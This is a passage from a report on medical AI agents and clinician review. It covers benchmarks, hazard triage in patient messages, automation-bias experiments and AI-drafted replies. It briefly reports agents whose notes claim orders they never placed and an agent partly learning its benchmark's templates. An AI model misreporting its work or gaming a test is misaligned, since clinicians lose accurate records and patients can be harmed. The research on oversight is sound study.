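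The best model in the original tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.67% of the tasks. It succeeded on 85.33% of the reading tasks (22 failures out of 150) but only 54% of the acting tasks (69 failures out of 150). Only a failure on an acting task can put a wrong order into the record or leave out a needed one. A reading error can mislead a doctor, but somebody still has to act on it. Reading errors can also make acting tasks fail, because an agent that misreads the date of the last HbA1c test will also get the order wrong.

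Later agents have surpassed those scores. In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues kept the simulated record but rebuilt the software around the model. The agent no longer had to write raw requests, and it gained a calculator and a memory. With these changes GPT-4.1, now an old model, reached 91%. *Empowering Locally Deployable Medical Agent via State Enhanced Logical Skills* (2026) reports a gain of 22.67 percentage points from adding a memory layer to a mid-sized open model. Many of the early failures therefore probably came from clumsy requests rather than poor medical judgement. But the memory in the second version adds an instruction after each failure, as *Medmarks* (2026) explains, and all 300 tasks come from ten templates, so the agent is partly learning the test.

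A pass on the acting tasks also does not show that the record server would accept the agent's orders, because MedAgentBench never sends them to the server. It checks that each order is readable data, returns a success message and grades the transcript. When Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) submitted agents' orders to the server in *Same Patient, Different Order*, the server rejected some that had received a success message.

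### Longer tasks and newer models

Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) fixed that problem in *PhysicianBench* by carrying out every order and then inspecting the record. Their 100 tasks are also much harder, taking 27 requests on average. The tasks come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a specialist reads the chart and answers a primary care doctor's question. In one example, the agent has to find a 72-year-old man's cholesterol and coronary calcium results, estimate his ten-year risk of heart disease and order a high-intensity statin.

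GPT-5.5, the best of twelve models, completed 46.3% of the tasks on a single attempt, but only 28% on all three of its attempts. Tasks have between six and seven checkpoints on average, and the agent must pass all of them to complete a task. An agent that passed each checkpoint 89% of the time, independently of the others, would complete about 46% of tasks. A doctor who received all of the agent's work on a task would therefore have to correct something more often than not, even if most of the agent's individual actions were right.

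The types of failure matter more for approval than the total number. Clinical reasoning accounted for 42.5% of GPT-5.5's failed checkpoints, documentation for 28.1%, carrying out actions for 19.4% and finding data for 10%. Outright wrong conclusions were rare. More often the agent had the right idea but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. When it failed to carry out an action, it had usually written the correct action in its note but never created the order.

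Per-action approval is poorly suited to catching that last failure, because the doctor sees the orders the agent has queued and a missing order isn't among them. Worse, the note implies that the test is on its way. Catching the omission requires comparing the note with the list of orders. Software could do this quite easily, but a clinic has to know that it needs the check.

Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.5 and have taken other tests. In Liu, Zhang and colleagues' *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a set of 75 tasks from Microsoft, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 57.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 50.7%. The tasks include answering questions from records, auditing records for bad data and reading scans, but not placing orders. *KlinikeBench* (2026) suggests that a model can be excellent at diagnosis but unreliable at operating a record. Claude Opus 5 reached the right diagnosis in 90.7% of its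 333 tasks but scored 44.1% on tool use and passed only 29.4% of tasks under strict scoring. On the online consultations in *TeleMedBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra passed 23.4% and Opus 5.5 passed 21.1%, and most models scored below 50% on medications. These tests differ too much to be ranked against each other or to show a trend.

The percentages would mean more beside a human score, and *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) provides one for primary care diagnosis. Across 150 cases, 20.7% of the physicians' answers were rated poor or very poor, compared with 4.7% for Anthropic's Opus model. Opus also did better at choosing tests and first treatments. The comparison didn't involve operating a health record, but it supports the case for giving agents more freedom, because a doctor who overrules an agent may be the one making the mistake.

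### The same task, five times

MedAgentBench scores one attempt per task. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave agents 50 of its tasks five times each, with nothing changed between attempts, and compared the orders instead of the scores. They used two small open models that a clinic could run on its own computers. At a common randomness setting, the larger model ordered something in 43 tasks, and in all 43 its orders differed between attempts. It placed an order on only some attempts in 26 tasks, and it changed the test, the dose or a recorded value in 28.

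In 22 of the 43 tasks, the orders differed across the five attempts but the grader gave every attempt the same failing mark, so the score didn't show the variation. With randomness turned almost off, the orders still varied in 11 of the 21 tasks where that model ordered anything, and in 3 of 20 for the smaller model. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't claim that these rates apply to other models, and larger ones may well be more consistent. But GPT-5.5's drop from 46% on one attempt to 28% on all three suggests that the problem isn't confined to small models.

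Inconsistency is a particular problem for advance authorisation. A medical director who approves a rule for HbA1c orders assumes that the agent will apply it the same way to similar patients. If it doesn't, even a careful reading of the rule won't tell the director what the agent will do. A clinic could avoid this by having ordinary software apply the rule and using the language model only for the parts of the task that require language.

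### Hazards in Medicaid patients' messages

Simulated records test whether an agent can follow instructions, but an agent that sorts patients' messages must also recognise danger however the patient describes it. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, tested this on 2,000 real messages from 1,679 people covered by Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The patients lived in Virginia, Washington and Ohio and sent the messages between January 2023 and November 2025. Three physicians read each message without seeing any AI output and found a hazard in 165 of them (8.2%). The hazards included worsening drug use and mental health symptoms, pregnancy problems and children's overdoses, so not all of them called for an ambulance.

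The researchers compared a decision-support system already in use, several simple classifiers and three leading language models from spring 2026. They told the language models to put safety first and to escalate when in doubt. The table shows the main results and two ways of using the tools to choose which messages a clinician reads.

| Tool or workflow | Hazards flagged, of 165 | Hazards missed | Messages flagged, of 2,000 |
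|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53 | 112 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 116 | 286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 162 | 13 |
| Simple word-based classifier, cautious setting | 141 | 24 | 1,458 |
| Any message that at least two of 13 tools flag | 155 | 10 | 1,756 |

The best language model missed two-thirds of the hazards. The system already in use did no better overall. One version caught 154 hazards but flagged 1,674 of the 1,835 harmless messages, and another caught four hazards. Basu and colleagues had decided beforehand that a tool should work alone only if it caught at least 80% of hazards and cleared at least 80% of harmless messages. No single tool met both thresholds, nor did any of the 217 voting combinations or 156 two-stage arrangements.

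Basu and colleagues conclude that the last two rows of the table are workable if a clinician reviews the flagged messages. A practice that adopted either workflow would still have to read most of its messages, and the results are only modestly better than choosing which messages to read at random. The cautious classifier sends 73% of messages to a clinician and catches 85.5% of hazards, while a random 73% would include about 73% of them. Under the two-tool rule, 244 messages go unread and 4.1% of them contain a hazard, half the rate among all messages.

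The figures also assume that the clinician recognises every hazard in the queue. Under the two-tool rule, the clinician would have to read about eleven messages for each real hazard, and nobody in the study did this under clinic conditions.

The tools may do better elsewhere. They saw one message at a time, without the patient's record, and could not ask questions. The researchers tried only one basic set of safety instructions, and newer models have since replaced the language models they tested. The patients were also unusual, averaging about four emergency visits a year. Even so, Claude Opus 4.7 did much worse on real messages than on made-up ones. On 41 messages that physicians had made up, it caught 81.5% of hazards, and all of them once it could look up similar labelled examples. On the real messages it caught 29.7%, and the same examples lowered that to 21.8%. A vendor could therefore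 report accurate results from made-up messages and still mislead a clinic about how well a tool would work on messages from its own patients.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

If a tool could flag its own doubtful answers, clinicians could concentrate on those. A model's ratings of its own confidence don't identify these answers well, because nearly all the ratings are high. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (November 2026), Qiu, Sun and colleagues instead asked whether the agent had gathered enough evidence for anyone to make a diagnosis.

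The agent first interviews a simulated patient, orders tests and submits a diagnosis. The method then works as follows:

1. Software removes the agent's reasoning and diagnosis, leaving only the history, examination, laboratory results and imaging.
2. The same model rates this evidence on five levels, from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient". The software reads the probability the model gives to each level instead of asking it to write an answer.
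3. The software corrects for the model's habit of preferring some levels, which it measures by asking the same question about blank input.
4. The levels count as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the score is their average weighted by probability. If the model gives 60% to the top level, 25% to the next, 10% to the middle and 5% to the one below, the score is 0.85.
5. Before the system goes live, the hospital runs it on 120 to 300 past cases with known diagnoses and sets a cutoff that accepts the top-scoring half.
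6. It then checks whether the accepted diagnoses are accurate enough. The target is 95% correct, after a statistical allowance for the small sample. If they fall short, the agent works through each case five times and the software accepts cases according to how well the answers agree. If that fails too, every case goes to a clinician.

The agent was wrong in 88 of 551 hospital cases covering seven common acute conditions. When the method accepted half the cases automatically and sent the other half to review, the reviewed half contained 85 of the 88 errors (96.59%). Running each case five times and accepting the answers that agreed did equally well, but needed about five times as much computing.

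Sending the 85 errors to a reviewer does not mean they would all be caught. If reviewers missed a fifth of them, 17 wrong diagnoses would get past a clinician, compared with three that no clinician saw. Concentrating the errors may help, because the agent is wrong in nearly a third of the cases sent for review, and a reviewer who often finds mistakes has less reason to stop looking. Qiu and colleagues still worry about automation bias, and recommend hiding the agent's diagnosis so that the clinician starts from the evidence. That would make the review more independent but slower.

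The method scores the evidence without using the diagnosis, so it can't detect a diagnosis that the evidence doesn't support. One patient had gallstones and an inflamed gallbladder, but the agent diagnosed biliary colic, a milder condition. The evidence scored 0.853 because the tests were thorough, and the method accepted the diagnosis. The agent got it right on four further attempts.

Results also depended heavily on the type of case. On 599 cases of acute abdominal pain, 96.67% of accepted diagnoses were correct, which was uncomfortably close to the target, and the system usually had to resort to five attempts. On 274 cases from many specialties, only 55.47% of accepted diagnoses were correct. A much stronger model raised this to 86.13%, still below a relaxed target of 90%, so the procedure sent every case to a clinician.

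That last set is the closest to primary care, where patients may come in with almost any problem. The procedure was safe there, but it saved no work. It might work better in primary care on narrower tasks. An agent that checks whether an HbA1c test is due needs a short and predictable list of evidence, and a clinic could measure how often a high score accompanies a correct order. Qiu and colleagues tested only diagnoses, so this use would still need testing.

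### What a copied record leaves out

In a test on simulated records, the right answer usually depends on what the record contains. If the invented patient's record were added to MedAgentBench, the spring HbA1c result from her specialist would be missing there too. The agent would order a test she doesn't need, and the grader, using the same incomplete record, would mark the order correct. A clinic can measure such errors only by looking outside its record, for instance by asking a sample of patients whether they have already had the test.

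Qiu and colleagues tested the effect of missing information in 181 patients with liver cancer. With full records, 98.9% of the diagnoses their method accepted were correct, but this fell to 84.6% when they removed all the imaging reports. Repeating the cases didn't solve the problem, because the agent often reached the same wrong answer each time. When only a few patients lacked imaging, none of them scored high enough for automatic acceptance. The method can apparently detect that a whole category of evidence is absent, but it is harder to detect one missing message about bleeding in an otherwise full chart.

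Simulations also leave out much of what happens in a clinic. PhysicianBench gives the agent a fresh copy of the record for each task, and nobody else changes it, so a specialist's result never arrives between the agent's reading and the doctor's signature. The simulation also doesn't include staff on leave or local protocols that differ from the guideline. A clinic can test for some of this by letting an agent prepare orders for a few weeks without showing them to anyone, then comparing them with what the staff did. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, reviewed 557 studies of medical agents and found the same reliance on benchmarks and controlled tests as Xu and colleagues. The studies covered safety and effects on workflow less consistently.

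The largest omission from these tests is the clinician who reviews the agent's orders. Liu and colleagues at Stanford list working with simulated physicians as a task for agents in future versions of their test. Until then, a clinic can learn from such tests how many wrong orders an agent might queue, but not how many of them a clinician would sign.

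## Experiments in which clinicians check AI output

Researchers can plant errors in AI output and count how many a clinician approves. A clinic can't easily measure this with its own drafts, because it doesn't know which ones are wrong.

### Four flawed drafts among eighteen

Biro and colleagues ran the experiment closest to everyday primary care and published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. They recruited 20 practising primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each physician worked through 18 invented patient messages. Every message came with an AI-drafted reply, which the physician could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained a significant error, and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes them:

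- One had a typo in the name of a medication.
- One gave COVID-19 vaccination advice based on outdated guidance.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One offered generic information about stomach viruses when the patient, a child, had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood.

A physician could catch the first two by reading the draft closely and knowing the current vaccine guidance. The other two drafts left something out, but nothing in their wording looked wrong. A physician could catch the omissions only by reading the patient's message, forming an opinion about it, and noticing that the reply didn't fit.

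On average, the 20 physicians missed 66.6% of the flawed drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one physician corrected all four flawed drafts. Between 13 and 15 physicians missed each error, according to epocrates. Only five flagged the ketoacidosis draft, which was probably the most dangerous and was among the most often missed.

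Between seven and nine physicians sent each flawed draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four physicians per draft must have edited the text and still left the error in. This is a problem for clinics that judge review by how much their staff edit. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots have needed to edit nearly all AI drafts before sending them, but a doctor can improve a message's tone and still overlook the blood clot.

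In a survey after the task, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trustworthy and 75% safe to use, so a clinic that relied on such a survey would have concluded that review was going well.

The two-thirds figure is still rough. It comes from 20 physicians and four errors, a small sample of the mistakes a language model can make. The patients were fictional, so nobody could be harmed and no physician knew their history. All 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so it is unknown how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply. The test was easier than real work in one respect, because the warning signs were in the message the physician was answering, whereas the invented patient with diabetes mentioned her bleeding in a message that somebody closed in September.

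### Why reviewers accept wrong output

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) traces the idea of automation bias to aviation research. A physician who sent the stomach-virus reply probably showed both effects the FDA warns about, accepting a wrong explanation and failing to look for a more serious one.

Researchers have proposed several causes. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on AI advice about infectious diseases, says that people tend to take the easiest path, and accepting an answer is easier than checking it. Biro and colleagues suggest that attention lapsed because most of the drafts were fine, and that a plausible draft narrows a physician's thinking. For example, a physician who has read "stomach virus" may interpret the child's symptoms as those of a stomach virus. Tired and overworked doctors may also welcome anything that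 might ease their workload. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, adds that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. If that holds for agents, doctors will check a visit summary drawn from years of notes less carefully than a single HbA1c order.

The remedy depends on the cause. Shorter queues would help an overworked doctor, but if the draft narrows the doctor's thinking, reading the patient's message first might help. Biro and colleagues didn't test which cause mattered most. At least part of the problem may have little to do with AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert.

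### Experience helps, but not enough

Dratsch and colleagues tested whether experience protects reviewers, in an older study of 27 radiologists. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. A rating that supposedly came from a new AI product appeared beside each image. In fact the researchers had chosen the ratings. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results:

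| Radiologists | Correct when the AI rating was correct | Correct when the AI rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the AI was right, so experience helped only when the AI was wrong. Even then, the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Sánchez cautions that the AI was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a deployed system would be, and that the readings had no consequences.

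In an eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers from the National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The sample is small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. Still, the result is worrying for clinics that use an agent to list care gaps, because doctors may stop looking for overdue care that isn't on the list.

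Primary care doctors can't be specialists in everything they see. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 experiment in breast imaging, also suggests that further training protects strongly against this, though it had only 20 residents. Many clinics would have a nurse or medical assistant check routine messages, and these studies are a reason to test these staff separately before assuming that they catch as many errors as a doctor.

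### Physicians given wrong advice

Newer trials use language models instead of mammogram ratings. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions.

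Physicians who received flawed suggestions in three of the six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received the original suggestions. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the scores average all six cases and the three flawed ones account for the whole gap, the physicians lost about 28 points on each flawed case. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so this estimate probably understates the effect of reading bad advice. Because all participants had taken the course, the trial shows that training didn't fully protect physicians from bad advice, but not whether it helped.

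A physician may also make the same mistake as the AI without seeing its answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment designed to allow for this. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients with hard-to-diagnose conditions. A diagnostic assistant listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions in only 140 of them, chosen at random.

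When the assistant's suggestion was wrong and the physicians could see it, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). When the suggestion was wrong but hidden, their diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40.4%). The difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, most of the matching errors would have happened anyway, because some cases mislead both doctors and software. A miss rate measured without such a comparison, like Biro and colleagues', measures how well review filters out errors, but not how much harm the AI did.

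Physicians with the assistant included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations, compared with 65% without it. The benefit came mostly from the harder cases. In the easiest quarter, physicians did slightly worse with the assistant, although Cusacovich and colleagues treat that result as exploratory. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. The unassisted physicians weren't allowed to look anything up, which probably made the assistant seem more useful.

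Reviewers also reject good advice. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on complex cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the physicians gained so little. A clinic that wants a doctor to approve every output should expect the doctor to reject or alter some correct outputs.

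### A physician reviews an interview conducted by AI

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a design in which the AI does most of the work before a physician sees the case. They used g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE"), a version of AMIE, Google's experimental system for talking to patients and reaching a diagnosis. g-AMIE may question a patient but may not give individual medical advice until a physician has reviewed the case. Vedadi and colleagues call this asynchronous oversight because the physician doesn't have to be present during the conversation. The AI has advance authorisation to take a history within fixed limits, but the diagnosis and treatment plan need per-action approval.

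A case goes through these steps:

1. The dialogue agent asks about symptoms, medical history and medicines. It forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to choose between them.
2. A second agent checks every reply for medical advice before the patient sees it, and rewrites the reply up to three times if necessary.
3. The dialogue agent summarises the conversation and asks the patient to correct any mistakes.
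4. A third agent writes a clinical note and drafts a message that tells the patient the likely diagnosis and next steps.
5. A physician opens the case in the "clinician cockpit", a screen that Google designed with the help of ten outpatient doctors. It shows the full transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right.
6. The physician edits the note and message, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

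The transcript makes the note easier to check because the physician can find a symptom the note leaves out without searching the whole record. In one case, g-AMIE left out the patient's abdominal pain and then used the supposed absence of pain as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder.

The researchers compared g-AMIE with two groups of clinicians working under the same rules. One group was 20 primary care physicians recruited as having no more than five years' experience, and the other was ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios, performing each scenario once for g-AMIE and once for each human group. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the cases without knowing who had taken the history. Other physicians then judged the results.

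| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual medical advice during the interview | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Most likely diagnosis was correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Independent physicians approved of the overall result after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

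Reviewers approved the g-AMIE message in 93.3% of cases, but the independent physicians considered the reviewer's decision appropriate in only half of them. That was still better than for the two human groups (40.0% and 28.3%). When the physicians faulted a decision, they usually did so because the reviewer hadn't edited the material properly.

The reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in about four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Edits improved the human groups' diagnoses more often, which may be partly because those diagnoses were worse to begin with and left more room for improvement. The reviewers consistently corrected invented details, and their edits improved the follow-up plans. They had no special training, and some said they wanted to contact the patient directly, which the cockpit didn't allow.

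Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than physicians in an earlier study spent on a full text consultation. The comparison is indirect because this study included no full consultations. The reviewing physicians spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on the human groups' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer.

Vedadi and colleagues warn that the experiment probably underestimates clinicians, who worked by text, without training, and under rules designed for an AI. Google ran and paid for the study. The researchers didn't plant a known set of errors, so there is no miss rate to compare with Biro and colleagues'. Their results suggest that even experienced doctors with the evidence in front of them can approve a message without improving it.

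### How many errors reach patients

The number of errors that survive review depends on three quantities:

errors reaching patients = drafts × error rate × miss rate

If 5% of the drafts a clinic's AI writes contain a significant error, and clinicians miss two-thirds of those errors, as in Biro and colleagues' experiment, then about 3 of every 100 messages would reach patients with a significant error. At 400 messages a week, that is about 13. The 5% is an assumption, and a clinic would have to measure its own rate, since agents in simulated records have failed far more often than that on difficult tasks.

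Miss rates vary a lot. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms, or heart tracings, in which clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. At that rate, about one of the five errors would get through. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, leaving about an eighth of them. Misheard words often look wrong on the page, which may explain the difference. *For the record* also notes that omissions are harder to find.

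The formula gives all errors equal weight, so a misspelt medicine counts as much as a mishandled case of ketoacidosis in a child. A clinic would do better to calculate the result separately for each kind of error. The formula also leaves out cases where a reviewer makes a correct draft worse, which the g-AMIE results suggest can happen.

### When errors become rarer

In Biro and colleagues' experiment, 4 of the 18 drafts (22%) were flawed. In the mammogram study, 30% of the ratings after the first ten were wrong, as were half of the suggestions in the Pakistani trial. A good agent should make errors much less often, but its reviewers may then miss a larger share of them.

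The best evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare comes from visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that it also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners, and that it has been hard to reduce.

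Patients still benefit when errors become rarer, even if reviewers miss a larger share of them. In 1,000 of Wolfe and colleagues' images, people would miss 35 of 500 targets when targets were common and three of ten when they were rare. Similarly, if the error rate in the clinic's 100 drafts fell from 5% to 1% and the reviewers missed every error, one would get through instead of three.

But each caught error would take far more of the reviewers' time. The table assumes that a clinician spends one minute on each of 100 drafts. The last miss rate is hypothetical and shows what might happen if reviewers became less attentive.

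| Error rate | Miss rate | Errors that get through | Errors caught | Reading time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Two-thirds | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1 hour |
| 5% | One-quarter | 1.3 | 3.8 | 27 minutes |
| 1% | Two-thirds | 0.7 | 0.3 | 5 hours |
| 1% | Nine-tenths | 0.9 | 0.1 | Nearly 17 hours |

Seventeen hours of checking might be justified to catch a missed blood clot, but hardly to catch a typo. The clinic could instead use those hours to phone patients whose messages mention worrying symptoms.

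The low-prevalence effect may not apply to reading drafts, because searching an image for a known kind of target differs from judging whether a reply suits a patient. Rarity can also have the opposite effect and make people quicker to call something a target. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people looking for cancerous blood cells, explains that the direction of the effect can depend on whether people are told after each decision if they were right. Doctors who approve AI drafts seldom get such prompt feedback. None of the experiments on physicians described here compared miss rates when errors were common and when they were rare, so a clinic can't assume that the two-thirds figure applies to a very accurate agent.

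### Changes to the screen

Showing reviewers the sources for an AI's answer can backfire, as Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They tested an AI system that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. First, 46 physicians answered each question unaided. They then saw the AI's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

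The system raised physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. It led them to correct 110 wrong answers and to change 23 right answers to wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues also looked at the cases where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the citations supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did.

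These numbers are small. The researchers also didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been more plausible. But many physicians gave up a correct answer they had committed to before seeing the AI's, even though committing first might have been expected to protect them. For the invented patient, an accurate link to her procedure history could make the colonoscopy flag look well supported even if the only record of the test were in a scanned letter.

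Explanations also have mixed effects. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians spot errors.

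Their figures for wrong diagnoses give less support to that conclusion. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 30.6% with a plain answer. The model had also made fewer mistakes when it reasoned step by step, which may account for part of the benefit. The clearest difference was harmful, as radiologists who received a ranked list of five diagnoses followed a wrong first choice in 63.3% to 80% of cases. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in an earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI advice still reduced clinicians' accuracy when visual explanations accompanied it.

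Case-specific warnings have the best support so far. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 AI-trained physicians judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an estimate of the advice's accuracy with a red, amber or green light. Three language models from different families produced the estimate. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small.

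The trial tested both cues together, so it isn't clear which one helped. The warning also depends on other models detecting the error. They may do this well for obvious mistakes planted by researchers, but less well when all the models have learned the same incorrect information or lack the same scanned letter. If they missed the error, the doctor would see a green light beside a wrong answer.

Two studies of non-clinicians suggest that a better display can improve confidence more than accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built a screen that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but weren't meaningfully more accurate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervising an agent often expressed high confidence after missing a defect that gave no outward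 sign. Those who caught one tended to spend longer on the task and pause more.

A visible failure seemed to make people in that study more careful, but only briefly. They fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after an obvious one, but in only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between.

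## Follow-up messages and replies drafted by AI in working clinics

In working clinics, researchers can use the electronic health record's logs to see what clinicians did with each AI draft and how long they took. Most of this research concerns AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, which health systems began piloting in 2023.

### From the patient's message to the reply

Details vary between health systems, but a draft usually reaches the clinician like this:

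1. A patient sends a message through the portal, and software sorts it by type.
2. The software selects some information from the patient's record.
3. A language model receives the message, the selected information and the health system's standing instructions, and writes a reply.
4. A clinician or another member of staff opens the message and sees the draft with it. In Epic's version, the choices are "Start with Draft" and "Start Blank Reply".
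5. Anyone who starts with the draft can edit it before sending it. Otherwise the draft is never sent.

The second step limits what the draft can get right. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of Epic's tool at Ohio State University in 2023 and 2024. For requests about paperwork, medicines and test results, the model had access to the patient's medication list and recent results. For all other messages, it received little more than the patient's name, age, allergies, pharmacy and future appointments. If a patient wrote about a new symptom, the model would therefore draft a reply without her medication list. It had no access to clinic notes for any message. Ohio State set these limits because of privacy, cost and the time the model had to respond.

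Most studies count a draft as "used" when somebody clicks "Start with Draft". That click comes before any editing, so a used draft may go out unchanged or almost entirely rewritten. If a clinician starts a blank reply instead, that choice doesn't show whether they read the draft first.

### How often clinicians use drafts, and what it saves

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found 23 studies of drafted replies, all from the United States. Only seven took place in live record systems, and all seven used GPT-4 inside Epic. Three of the seven (English et al., Afshar et al. and Garcia et al.) reported how often staff used the drafts.

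Two larger studies followed. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 health professionals in New York, and NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* gives the number of messages as more than 55,000. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) reports a year-long pilot with 323 clinicians and support staff in 13 specialties.

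| Live study | Size | Drafts used | Measured effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and colleagues | 119 staff, 21,323 drafts | 12% | None reported |
| Afshar and colleagues | 27 physicians, later joined by 17 nurses | 17.5%, later 35.8% | None reported |
| Garcia and colleagues | 162 staff, 9,621 drafts | 20% | No change in reading or writing time |
| New York | 75 staff, over 55,000 messages | 19.4% | Replies reached patients 6.76% sooner |
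| 13 specialties | 323 staff | 38% | 13 seconds saved per message |

The 13 seconds in the last row is an average across jobs. Support staff saved 23 seconds a message and clinicians saved three, so a doctor who answers 40 messages a day would save two minutes.

Drafts can also take time. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* found that 122 physicians at UC San Diego spent longer reading when they had drafts, took just as long to reply, and sent longer replies. Reading time counts against drafts in such studies, but some of it may be the checking clinicians must do to approve a draft safely. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of drafted replies, also found that time savings were inconsistent and that drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies.

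The time figures are hard to interpret. In a more recent study, *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026), patients waited longer for replies after clinicians adopted a drafting tool, although replies came faster when clinicians used its drafts. After-hours work didn't fall. Replies that used drafts may have been faster because clinicians chose drafts for the easy messages, which they would have answered quickly anyway.

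Staff often feel that AI drafts help even when the drafts don't save them time. In Garcia and colleagues' study, scores for task load and work exhaustion fell, although the time spent on messages didn't change. Correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing a reply from scratch, which would benefit overworked doctors.

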